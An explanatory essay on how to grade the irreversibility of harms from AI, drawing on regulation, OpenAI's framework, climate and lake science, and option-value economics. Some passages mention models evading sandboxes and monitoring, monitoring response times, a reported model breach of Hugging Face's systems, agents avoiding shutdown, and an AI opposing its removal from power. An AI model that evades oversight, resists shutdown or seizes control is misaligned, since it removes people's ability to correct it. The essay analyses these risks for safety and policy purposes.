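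The exclusion sensibly stops companies from citing an easily corrected decision as proof that the harm is easily repaired. "Outcome" could mean either the decision or its consequences, so without the exclusion, a company could argue that its benefits-screening system is low-risk because a clerk can overturn any decision with a few keystrokes. But a family that went without income for three months may have lost its home by the time the decision is corrected. The drawback is that the exclusion puts a short, fully remedied interference with someone's rights in the same category as a death.

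The Act's other criteria include how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override a decision that may lead to harm. An override can prevent damage before it occurs, so this criterion concerns people's ability to stop a system rather than to repair what it has done. The provisions for Annex III uses take effect on December 2, 2027.

### "Irremediable" in OpenAI's framework

Company policies use the idea differently, to choose which dangers deserve close attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures and prepares safeguards for, if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (nobody could bring the outcome about in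 the same way without frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

The fifth criterion covers outcomes whose severe harms people feel immediately, or whose severe harms are inevitable because no feasible measures can remedy them. Either condition is enough, as in the Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible", so a sudden harm qualifies even if people could later repair all of it. The second condition concerns harms that nobody can prevent once the outcome has occurred, not damage that nobody can repair afterwards. When someone releases an engineered virus, for example, most of the deaths are still to come, and the outcome meets this condition if there is no feasible way to prevent them. A slower harm could cause permanent damage from the first day and still fail the criterion if people had a feasible way to stop the rest.

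The criterion, then, picks out harms that leave no chance to respond. OpenAI's later monitoring rules suggest how short that chance may be. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A harm that takes less than an hour could therefore be complete before anyone stopped it.

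"Feasible" presumably takes cost into account, because a remedy that nobody could afford is hardly feasible. But it sets a single cut-off rather than a scale. OpenAI hedges once, calling the risk from AI self-improvement "potentially irremediable", but the doubt is about whether the risk meets the cut-off, not where it falls on a scale. Once a category qualifies, its degree of irreversibility has no further stated role, and the amount of caution depends on capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and development must halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

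Because the framework sorts capabilities rather than harms, a single category can contain very different kinds of damage. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the Astra model is the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, since it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After an attack, an operator can patch a flaw and rebuild a server, but nobody can take back military secrets that a thief has copied.

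The framework contains one clear example of a harm that destroys the means of repair. OpenAI warns that a model that can act on its own for long periods and evade sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and limit all its other risks. Such a failure might do little direct damage at first, but it would matter because of the harms the company could no longer correct.

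The framework's wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still sorts its assessments by Tracked Category and High and Critical levels.

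### Ranking kinds of harm

Even if restoration cost can't grade single harms independently of severity, it might still be possible to rank whole kinds of harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) attempts this by sorting 66 types of harm into eleven categories and ranking the categories by irreversibility. Environmental harm is first, followed by harm to physical infrastructure, bodily harm, and psychological harm. Reputational, social and political, digital, legal, and relational harms come next. Economic harm to organizations is tenth, and financial or occupational harm to individuals is last.

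The top and bottom of the list are plausible enough, but the ranking has little support. Khan and Prithula describe each irreversibility rank in a sentence or two and state no method, though elsewhere they score how strongly eleven ethical theories condemn each category and report averages and significance tests. The descriptions also use different criteria: recovery over centuries for ecosystems, expense for infrastructure, the success of treatment for trauma, and lingering stigma for reputations. Financial harm ranks last because of restitution, insurance and welfare payments. This counts compensation as reversal, which is fair for lost savings but less so for a lost career.

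Khan and Prithula seem to have the second and third places in their ranking in the wrong order. They describe damage to infrastructure as partly reversible but slow and expensive to repair, and add that loss of life can make it irreversible. But deaths are bodily harm, which they rank lower. A collapsed bridge with nobody on it is a clear case of damage that is costly but possible to repair.

Even a careful method would struggle to rank categories this broad, because each includes both trivial and permanent harms. Bodily harm covers both a bruise and a death, so a single rank can't describe both well. Ranks also give only an order, and the gap between first and second might be far larger than the gap between fifth and sixth. Multiplying a harm's size by its rank therefore doesn't give a meaningful amount of caution.

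Khan and Prithula's survey of ethical theories is more useful. They report that reversibility matters a lot to utilitarians, because lasting harms do more damage, but plays only a minor role in rights-based theories, since a violation is wrong even if somebody later remedies it. That difference helps make sense of the EU AI Act's rule that no adverse impact on fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. Someone who reasons from rights can accept that rule without thinking that the victim's situation is beyond repair.

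The ranking is weakest on the outcomes that cause the most concern about AI. It does not list human extinction separately. The entry closest to permanent disempowerment is "Loss of individual control, agency, and choice", which falls under political, legal and expressional harm, along with wrongful legal actions. That category ranks eighth of eleven, below damaged reputations and lost data, and its description includes legal redress and public apology as partial remedies.

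## Grading by recovery time

A second reply to the objection is that a harm is irreversible only relative to a period. If a polluted bay will be clean again in ten years, the damage is irreversible for this summer's swimmers but not for their grandchildren. On this account, a harm is more irreversible the longer it takes for the earlier state, or one as good, to return. This excludes the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible, because recovery time measures how long the damaged state lasts.

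### Choosing the timescale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility by recovery time in the glossary to its sixth assessment. It calls a disturbed state of a system irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take "substantially longer than the time scale of interest". Damage that would take 300 years to repair naturally is therefore irreversible for an engineer planning a sea wall to last 80 years, but reversible for someone thinking about the next 10,000.

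The definition needs adjusting before it fits harms from AI. It counts only recovery through natural processes, which makes sense for an ice sheet, but recovery from most AI harms depends on what people do. If a hospital loses its computer records, for example, someone has to restore them. The definition also leaves the user to choose the timescale of interest.

Research on climate tipping points uses two time horizons. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system keeps itself going even if warming stops. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay and Lenton, 2022) counts a tipping point as relevant to policy only if human activity could trigger it within a "political" horizon of under 100 years and the resulting change would appear within an "ethical" horizon. Earlier work set the ethical horizon at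 about 1,000 years, and the paper extends it to about 10,000 to include slow but irreversible changes in ice sheets. Its central estimates of how long collapse would take are 10,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet and 2,000 for West Antarctica, so on those figures the older horizon would have left out both.

These horizons limit how far ahead people look for causes and effects. They don't measure recovery, since 10,000 years is how long Greenland's ice might take to disappear, not to come back. The extension also suggests that the judgment about what matters came before the number. That seems reasonable for ice sheets, but it means a horizon can't settle a dispute about whether something matters. Someone who wants to call a 200-year loss of human control irreversible can choose the political horizon, and an opponent can choose the ethical one. Sunstein's difficulty about choosing a description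 therefore also applies to choosing a number, although a stated number is easier to challenge.

### When removing the cause is not enough

Recovery doesn't always begin when people remove the cause of the harm. In systems with hysteresis, the path back to the old state differs from the path out of it, so returning the cause to its old level doesn't bring the old state back.

*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) describes the well-documented case of Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which was created by land reclamation in 1957 and has an average depth of 1.5 meters. At first the water was clear, and stoneworts, a kind of water plant, covered much of the bottom. Then treatment plants and farmland streams fed phosphorus into the lake. In the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per liter, the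 water plants disappeared and blooms of cyanobacteria replaced them.

In 1979 the lake's managers cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square meter to about 1. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the sediment. The stoneworts returned only when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per liter, half the level at which they had vanished, and for years they grew only in the shallows. Commercial fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Zebra mussels came back and filtered the water, and from 1996, 17 years after the phosphorus cut, the whole lake was clear.

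Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone can't prove cause and effect. But if they are right about the bream, the lake's recovery time depended on whether people reduced the fish as well as the phosphorus, and not on the pollution alone. Under the IPCC's definition, the recovery time would be the time the lake needed without the fishing boats, which might have been much longer.

Ice sheets seem to behave similarly. Ice can grow to cover all of Greenland only when the world is less than about 0.5°C warmer than before industrialization, but an ice sheet that already exists can survive more warmth, according to *Updated assessment suggests >1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the tipping-point assessment. Cooling the planet to just below the temperature at which the ice began to collapse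 would therefore not regrow it.

Hysteresis makes recovery harder without ruling it out. A standard mathematical model of a lake, which *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* sets out, also allows for real permanence. If the lake holds an amount X of phosphorus now, the amount at the next step is

X − bX + X^q / (1 + X^q) + a

Here b is the share of phosphorus that the lake loses, the fraction is what the sediment releases back into the water, and a is new pollution. Suppose q = 2, b = 0.4, and all pollution stops, so a = 0. If X is below 0.5, the lake loses more than the sediment releases and gradually clears. If X is just above 0.5, the sediment releases more than the lake loses, and X climbs to 2 and stays there. With b = 0.6, the lake always clears. A spill that pushes X just above 0.5 would therefore be permanent in the first lake but temporary in the second, and nobody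 could tell which lake they had by looking at the water.

Such traps may be less common than the models suggest. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the northeastern United States. If lakes have two stable states, the data should fall into a clear group and a murky group. No such groups appeared, and in five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, a measure of algae. Lake Veluwe is easier to reconcile with this result than it first seems, because its algae also fell promptly with the phosphorus, and only the plants and clear water lagged. Long delays can also occur without two stable states. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* cites a review of 35 cases in which most lakes took 10 to 15 years to settle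 after phosphorus inputs fell, apparently because their sediment kept releasing old phosphorus.

Withdrawing an AI system could leave a similar lag. If hospitals relied on AI for diagnosis for 30 years and then switched it off, most doctors who had worked without it would have retired, leaving few people to train new ones. The hospitals' recovery time would depend on how long that training took, however quickly the AI could be switched off.

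### What permanence adds to a loss

Suppose a harm causes a loss of D each year until recovery, which occurs at a constant yearly rate m, so recovery takes 1/m years on average. Suppose also that the decision-maker discounts later losses at a yearly rate r. At r = 1%, a loss a century from now counts for a little over a third of the same loss today.

The chance that the harm is still there after t years is e^(−mt), and a loss at that time has a weight of e^(−rt). Multiplying these by D and adding up over all future time gives

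expected loss = D / (r + m)

For an average recovery time of 10 years, m is 0.1. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected loss is D / 0.11, or about 9D. If the harm never ends, m is zero and the loss is D / 0.01 = 100D.

| Average recovery time | Expected loss at r = 1% | Expected loss at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9D | 10D |
| 100 years | 50D | 91D |
| 1,000 years | 91D | 500D |
| 10,000 years | 99D | 909D |
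| Never | 100D | 1,000D |

At an annual discount rate of 1%, a permanent harm is only twice as bad as one that lasts a century on average. At 0.1%, it is 11 times as bad. In general, a permanent harm is 1 + m/r times as bad as one that ends at rate m, where r is the discount rate. How much permanence matters therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, which isn't a property of the harm.

The discount rate works much like a time horizon. If the rate is r per year, a harm with an average recovery time of 1/r years has exactly half the expected loss of a permanent one. That recovery time is 100 years at a rate of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%, close to the political horizon and the older ethical horizon respectively. People who disagree about which horizon to use may be disagreeing about how much the distant future counts.

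People could disagree about the discount rate, r, for several reasons. Some discount because they care less about later harms, which is hard to defend when the victims are people not yet born. Others expect future people to be richer and better able to bear a loss. Even someone who cares about all generations equally has a reason to discount, because whatever the harm took away might not have lasted anyway. If unrelated disasters would end civilization at a rate of 0.1% a year, r should be at least 0.1%. If r is zero, a permanent harm has an infinite expected loss however small it is each year, so a trivial permanent nuisance would, oddly, outrank any temporary catastrophe.

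Economic models of the environment often use much higher discount rates. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* models the climate, fisheries and farming, each with a chance of collapse, a chance of recovery and a discount factor for each time step. Its discount factors range from 0.95 to 0.99. Even at 0.99, a permanent loss counts as only 100 time steps' worth of damage.

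The formula also shows why recovery time doesn't justify an irreversibility premium. Compare a harm that causes a loss of 11 units a year and lasts 10 years on average with one that causes a loss of 1 unit a year forever. At a discount rate of 1%, both have an expected loss of 100, so a regulator who uses that rate has no reason to pay more to avoid the permanent harm. At 0.1%, the expected losses are about 109 and 1,000. The regulator should then pay far more to avoid the permanent harm, but only because its expected loss is larger. Recovery time alone differs from severity, but like the ratio for restoration cost, it ignores the size of the loss, and correcting for size turns it into a measure of severity.

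### Recovery to what, and for whom

The formula works only if everyone can tell when a harm has ended. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that civilization could recover from a collapse without recreating today's institutions or technologies, as long as people regain enough capacity for a viable human future. Lake Veluwe supports this kind of standard. Few people would deny that it recovered, although the original lake was little more than a decade old when it turned murky.

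Under the looser standard, people can disagree about whether a new state is as good as the old one. People born long after a collapse may be content with what they have because they have known nothing else. Their contentment is some evidence that the new state is as good, but it would be weak if the new rulers controlled what they learned about the past. Anyone who predicts recovery "within a century" should therefore say in advance which things have to return, such as a certain life expectancy or the ability to remove a government.

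Deaths are harder to grade by recovery time, because the people who died do not return even if the population returns to its old size. Almost nobody alive at the start of a 100-year collapse would live to see it end. The loss can be split into a permanent part, the deaths, and a temporary part, the hardship that lasts until society recovers. Suppose the deaths amount to a loss of 500 units, and the survivors and their descendants lose another 10 units a year until recovery, which takes 50 years on average. At a discount rate of 1%, the hardship comes to 10 / (0.01 + 1/50), or about 333 units, for a total of 833. Shortening the average recovery time to 10 years reduces the hardship to about 91 units but does not change the 500 units lost to deaths.

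Someone who survives the collapse but dies before the recovery is in a different position. The formula counts the years of hardship but ignores who bears them. Good lives in the next century do not compensate people who had bad ones in this century, just as paying a victim's neighbor would not compensate the victim. Recovery time can't measure this unfairness.

### Remote chances

Recovery may also be possible but extremely unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts a collapse as destroying that potential even if a remote chance of recovery remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

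The arithmetic supports this choice. Suppose a collapse has a 1% chance of being the kind people recover from in a century on average, and a 99% chance of being permanent. At r = 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000D + 0.01 × 91D, or about 991D. Treating the collapse as permanent would overstate the loss by less than 1%.

But a small yearly chance of recovery may add up to a large one over time. If the chance is one in a million each year, the expected loss at r = 0.1% is still 999D, yet the chance of recovery within a million years is about 63%. Someone who discounts would call this collapse effectively permanent, while someone who cares equally about every period of humanity's future might not. Ord's definition is about the whole of that future, so the overall chance of recovery seems to be the relevant one.

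A small chance that a harm is permanent has a much larger effect. At r = 0.1%, a harm that lasts 10 years on average has an expected loss of about 10D. A 1% chance that it will last forever doubles the expected loss to about 20D. At r = 1%, the same chance adds only about a tenth. A forecast that AI-caused damage would "probably take a decade to repair" may therefore leave out half of the expected loss, because it gives only a single best estimate of recovery time.

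### What could show that a collapse would last

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that we can't infer permanence from a failure to recover by some date. An assessment that measures non-recovery by a given year should report exactly that. A claim of irreversible loss also needs an explanation of why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. They add that a low estimated chance of recovery reflects our uncertainty and doesn't show that the loss is irreversible.

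Under the recovery model, we would learn little by waiting to see whether a collapse is permanent. If the average recovery time were 10 years, the chance of no recovery within 50 years would be under 1%, so 50 years without recovery would make an average that short very hard to believe. If the average were 100 years, the chance would be about 61%, so those 50 years would be little help in judging whether recovery will take a century or never come. Telling a 1,000-year recovery from a permanent loss would take thousands of years.

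Regulators don't need to meet Sienicki and Sienicki's demanding standard for most decisions. At a discount rate of r = 0.1%, a collapse that lasts 10,000 years on average is already 91% as bad as one that never ends. Good evidence that recovery would take many millennia would therefore justify nearly the same precautions as proof of permanence. The difference between a very long collapse and a permanent one matters mainly to people whose discount rate is close to zero.

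Judging whether a society could recover from a collapse requires evidence about the routes by which it could rebuild, each of which adds to the chance of recovery. If survivors could rebuild from stored records at a rate of 1% a year, or from a region that escaped the worst at another 1%, the combined rate is 2% a year and the average recovery time is 50 years. With one of those routes closed, the average is 100 years. The collapse is permanent only if every route is closed, so evidence of terrible damage is not enough to show permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one left people with the knowledge and coordination to rebuild.

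A forecast that recovery would take decades would be credible if people already knew how to replace what was lost. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to build transformers or train operators, and utilities can test whether they can restart a grid without the AI systems that normally run it. Past wars and disasters offer some guidance, but they probably make recovery look too easy. Countries have often rebuilt with food, fuel and machinery from unaffected places, and a worldwide collapse might leave none.

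A forecast that recovery would take centuries would need evidence that survivors had lost the ability to make replacements as well as the things themselves. It would help to know how many people a chip factory or a drug industry depends on, how much of their knowledge exists only in their heads or in AI systems, and whether a much smaller population could support so many specialists. No past collapse is a close match. Severe disasters have never ended humanity or removed every prospect of recovery, but, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, that doesn't guarantee recovery from the next one.

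The recovery rate may also change over time, although the formula treats it as constant. Survivors might get better at rebuilding, or books might rot and the last trained engineers die, so that recovery becomes less likely with each year that passes. Suppose the rate starts at 2% a year and shrinks by 2% a year. The rates for all future years then add up to about 1, and the chance that recovery never comes is e^(−1), or about 37%. A collapse could therefore become permanent gradually rather than at any single moment. This makes evidence of how fast skills and records decay at least as important as evidence of how many people survive the first year.

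Comparing policies by the share of catastrophes that are recoverable can be misleading. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 2% chance of a permanent one, so that 80% of catastrophes are recoverable. If new safeguards cut both chances to 1%, the recoverable share falls to 50%, even though the chance of permanent loss has halved. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging safeguards by this share alone.

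The claim that recovery would never come is most secure for extinction, because nobody would be left to attempt it. If people survived, even in scattered groups, they would have many generations in which to try, so the claim would hold only if something kept preventing recovery. An AI system that held power and opposed every attempt to remove it could do that. Whether it could do so for ever would depend partly on whether it still needed people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. If it did, refusing to work would remain one possible route to recovery. Evidence that machines could maintain and replace all their own equipment would strongly support the claim that recovery would never come.

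## Grading by the loss of future options

Restoration cost and recovery time both describe the damage, but irreversibility can also be a feature of the decision that led to it. A decision is more irreversible the more it reduces the worthwhile choices people have later. Sunstein bases the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this sense, which he calls distinctive and plausible. It excludes trivial cases such as Jones's choice between tennis and work, since Jones can choose between them again tomorrow.

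### The redwood forest

The standard example comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Arrow and Fisher. A public authority must either keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If it keeps the forest this year, it can still allow logging next year, but if it allows logging now, the old forest is effectively gone, whatever it later learns about the value of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an authority unsure of the costs and benefits should lower its estimate of the expected benefits of logging to account for the option it would lose.

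The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. He called a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the variety of choices open to people in the future. Both "greatly" and "for a long time" allow for degrees. The definition also doesn't require damage, so a 30-year office lease counts as fairly irreversible even if the office is excellent.

Fisher later set out three conditions, quoted by Sunstein, under which a reversible alternative has extra value:

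- The future costs and benefits of the alternatives are uncertain.
- The passage of time is likely to resolve or reduce that uncertainty.
- At least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

The extra value disappears if any of these is missing. For example, if the authority could regrow the forest overnight for free, it could log now and undo the logging if that turned out to be a mistake.

Sunstein finds the same reasoning in private life. Where law or custom makes divorce difficult, a couple has more reason to keep their options open before marrying. But the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and sometimes means missing the only good time to take it.

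### A deployment decision over two periods

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system for two periods. In each period the system is in use, society gains 10 units of value if it is benign and loses 30 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 0.2, and tests will show which it is at the end of the first period, whether or not the system is in use. Nobody can withdraw the system once it is deployed, and the two periods count equally.

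The expected value of deployment is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in each period, or 4 in total. An analyst who asked only whether deployment would do more good than harm would approve it. But if the company waits, it can deploy in the second period only if the system has turned out to be benign, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is twice as good, even though it gives up an expected gain of 2 in the first period. (If people could learn the truth only by using the system, waiting would teach them nothing and would be worth just 2.)

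The answer depends on the chance of harm, p. Deploying now is worth 2 × (10 − 40p) and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above one in seven, or about 14%. An analyst who ignored the prospect of learning would approve deployment at any p below 25%. The prospect of learning therefore reverses the decision when p is between 14% and 25%. Below 14%, the company should deploy at once even though it can never take the system back. At 10%, for example, deploying now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9.

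This is a problem when nobody has a reliable figure for p. If experts can say only that it lies between 5% and 20%, the calculation supports either choice. The OECD observes that waiting may still help in such cases, because people may learn more about the probabilities. That seems right, but a regulator still wouldn't know how much the wait is worth.

### Two harms of equal severity

Restoration cost and recovery time both became measures of severity once they accounted for the size of a harm. The loss of options better separates irreversibility from severity. In the example, the harmful version of the system does 30 units of damage in each of two periods. Suppose the harmful version of a second system does all 60 units in the first period, before the test results arrive. If nobody can withdraw either system, deploying either one is worth 4.

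Now suppose the company can withdraw either system for free after the first period. Withdrawing the first system prevents the remaining 30 units of damage, so deploying it now is worth 10 instead of 4. Withdrawing the second prevents no damage, so deploying it now is still worth 4. Waiting is worth 8 in both cases. The company should therefore deploy the first system immediately and hold back the second, although the two are equally likely to be harmful and would do the same total damage if left running.

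The case for extra caution depends on what people will learn and whether they will still be able to use it, so no one can assign each harm a fixed irreversibility premium. Delaying the same system might be justified if good tests are about to finish, but not if none are planned.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws the stronger conclusion that AI systems designed to maximize expected utility are structurally biased toward irreversible action because they treat a decision as a one-shot calculation. This criticism is fair for a system that compares only acting now with never acting. But the 8 units from waiting are themselves an expected value, so a system that also considered waiting would choose it. The OECD makes the same point about cost-benefit analysis, saying that the rule still uses expected values and that option value is a reminder to compare all the possible courses of action. An analyst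 who has done so shouldn't add a premium for irreversibility.

### Two ways to put a number on it

Economists have measured option value in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Arrow and Fisher's version, often called quasi-option value, compares choosing with knowledge and choosing without it, on the assumption that the company has held back in the first period:

quasi-option value = expected value of the best choice in each case − value of the best single choice for all cases

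With knowledge, the company expects 8 in the second period. Without it, the company's best choice is to deploy anyway, with an expected value of 2. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 2 = 6. It can never be negative, because someone with knowledge can still make the choice they would have made without it. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk.

The other version comes from the theory of business investment, where Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it standard. It measures how much the company gains from being able to postpone the decision. Without that ability, the company would deploy now and expect 4 instead of 8, so the ability is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two versions are formally equivalent. They agree whenever the company would have held back even without the prospect of learning,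 but here it would have deployed, and the figures differ. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate concepts.

Which measure a regulator needs depends on the question. The company should pay up to 4 units for the ability to wait. But if a conventional appraisal has already valued deploying now at 4 units and deploying later without new information at 2, the regulator should correct it by subtracting 6 from the value of deploying now.

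### When withdrawal is possible but expensive

Few deployments are impossible to undo. Suppose the company can withdraw a harmful system after the first period at a cost of c. It will do so only if c is below 30, the damage the system would otherwise cause in the second period. In that case, deploying now is worth 2 in the first period and 8 − 0.2c in the second, for a total of 10 − 0.2c.

| Cost of withdrawal | Deploying now | Waiting |
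|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 or more, or impossible | 4 | 8 |

By waiting, the company gives up an expected gain of 2 and avoids an expected withdrawal cost of 0.2c, where c is the cost of withdrawing the system. Waiting is therefore better when c is more than 10. If c is 20, the company ought to wait, even though it would certainly withdraw a harmful system and most people would therefore call the deployment reversible. A regulator who reserved caution for deployments that nobody could undo would miss every case in which c is between 10 and 30.

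The company may also be unsure whether withdrawal will work. If withdrawal has a probability q of proving impossible and is otherwise free, deploying now is worth 10 − 6q, and waiting is better if q is above one in three. The company could easily have that much doubt about a shutdown procedure that has never been tried on a system in heavy use.

Economists who study investment have long treated reversibility as a scale of this kind, running from free reversal to complete irreversibility. Abel and Eberly (1996), in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, consider a firm that can buy equipment at one price and sell it only at a lower one. The firm does best to buy more when an extra unit would earn more than an upper threshold, sell when it earns less than a lower threshold, and do nothing in between. For the same reason, a hospital might sensibly keep an AI system it would not buy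 today, since removing the system could cost more than keeping it.

*The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* goes further and represents the degree of reversibility as a single number. It notes that economists have suggested that the ordinary rule, to invest when expected benefits exceed costs, gets the timing right only when investment is reversible. The rule also gets the timing right in the deployment example when withdrawal is free, because the company should then wait only if the chance of harm is above 25%, which is exactly where the rule would reject deployment.

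Markets provide some evidence of how irreversible an equipment purchase is. *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility* (Baley and Blanco, 2024) uses data on individual investments to help estimate the gap between purchase and resale prices. The loss from withdrawing an AI system is harder to observe, since much of it would fall on users who had reorganized their work around the system and never put a monetary value on going back.

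Irreversibility does not always lead to less of something. A firm that can't resell its equipment buys more cautiously, but it is stuck with what it has when demand falls. In an earlier paper, *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1995), Abel and Eberly show that such a firm may end up with more capital or less, even in the long run, than one that can resell freely. AI systems that are hard to remove might likewise spread slowly and still become more common than systems that are easy to remove.

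The example also makes deployment all or nothing. When a company can choose how widely to deploy, the prospect of learning usually favors a smaller first step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized. It fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

### How much the option is worth in practice

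Estimates of option value from real cases vary widely. In 1996, Albers, Fisher and Hanemann studied Khao Yai National Park in Thailand, dividing it into four plots that the government could preserve, use lightly or convert to farming and plantations over three periods. Option value was only 1.6% of the total value, but without it one of the inner plots would not have been preserved, and the preserved area would have been half as large.

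The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica with a similarly modest result. Uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. At Clear Lake in Iowa, however, researchers asked residents about paying for cleaner water now or deciding a year later, when they would know more. The compensation residents implicitly required for giving up the chance to learn was over 75% of the average amount they would pay. The survey had only 158 respondents, so this figure is rough.

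A premium of 1.6% matters only where the alternatives are close. The larger premium in the deployment example comes from the assumption that a single period of testing reveals for certain whether the system is benign or harmful. If the tests are instead right with probability a in either case, and the company follows them, waiting is worth 14a − 6. This exceeds the 4 units from deploying now only if the tests are right more than about 71% of the time. Whether delay preserves valuable options therefore depends on the plan for using it.

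### Ranking positions by flexibility

A regulator who can't estimate these values might still be able to say which of two positions leaves more choices open. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, made this idea precise by looking at which later positions people can reach from their current one, and at what cost. One position is more flexible than another if, on any given budget, people can reach from it everything they could reach from the other, and more. Cash is more flexible than a specialized machine because someone with cash can buy the machine at its list price, but someone who owns the machine may get little for it. Jones and Ostroy tie the value of flexibility to how much the decision-maker expects to learn.

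The ordering is hard to dispute where it applies, but it often can't rank two positions. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), thousands of people can adapt the model, but the developer can no longer recall it. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can withdraw the model, but outsiders can't change it. Each position includes choices that the other lacks, so neither is more flexible in this sense.

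Counting the options would settle such cases. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that any ranking of menus by freedom must rank them by their number of options if it meets three conditions: all menus with one option offer equal freedom, a menu of two options offers more than either option alone, and adding the same new option to two menus never changes which one ranks higher. The result is hard to accept, though the conditions seem harmless, because it implies that a second brand of bottled water would add as much freedom as the right to vote. Amartya Sen objected that three dreadful options do not give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones.

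### Measuring an AI agent's side effects

AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to stop agents from damaging their surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster. Nobody can list every object a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects.

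One simple penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer return to its starting state. This penalty is the same for every degree of irreversibility, so once an agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a graded alternative called relative reachability. It measures how much harder each possible state of the world is for the agent to reach now than if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average of these losses across all states.

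A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states. An agent that has touched nothing can reach all eight, but after it breaks one vase, it can reach only four. Averaged over the eight states, and ignoring how long each takes to reach, the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking the second vase raises it to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. The penalty now increases with each broken vase, but by less each time. It would also be the same if one vase were a priceless antique and the other two came from a supermarket.

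In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a different measure, attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main task. The agent incurs a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. In small simulated worlds, even randomly chosen goals were often enough to prevent damage, and in one test the agent did not disable its off-switch. The following year Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a more complicated simulation. With a single random goal, the agent avoided many side effects while still completing its task.

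Both measures concern what the agent can do, which is at best a proxy for what people can do. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, most possible goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its own options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. If people can't shut an agent down, they have fewer options even though the agent has more.

These methods have had little visible influence on how companies control today's AI agents. A language model that sends emails and edits databases has no manageable list of states to compare. Developers mostly limit its permissions, run it in isolated environments and have it ask before it deletes something, which leaves people to judge which changes matter.

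### Why options need weights

Counting options fails partly because the count depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A choice of travel date can count as one option or 365. This is the same difficulty about descriptions that Sunstein raises, and it also affects measures of influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses one such measure, under which a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit of information because the agent can only press it or leave it.

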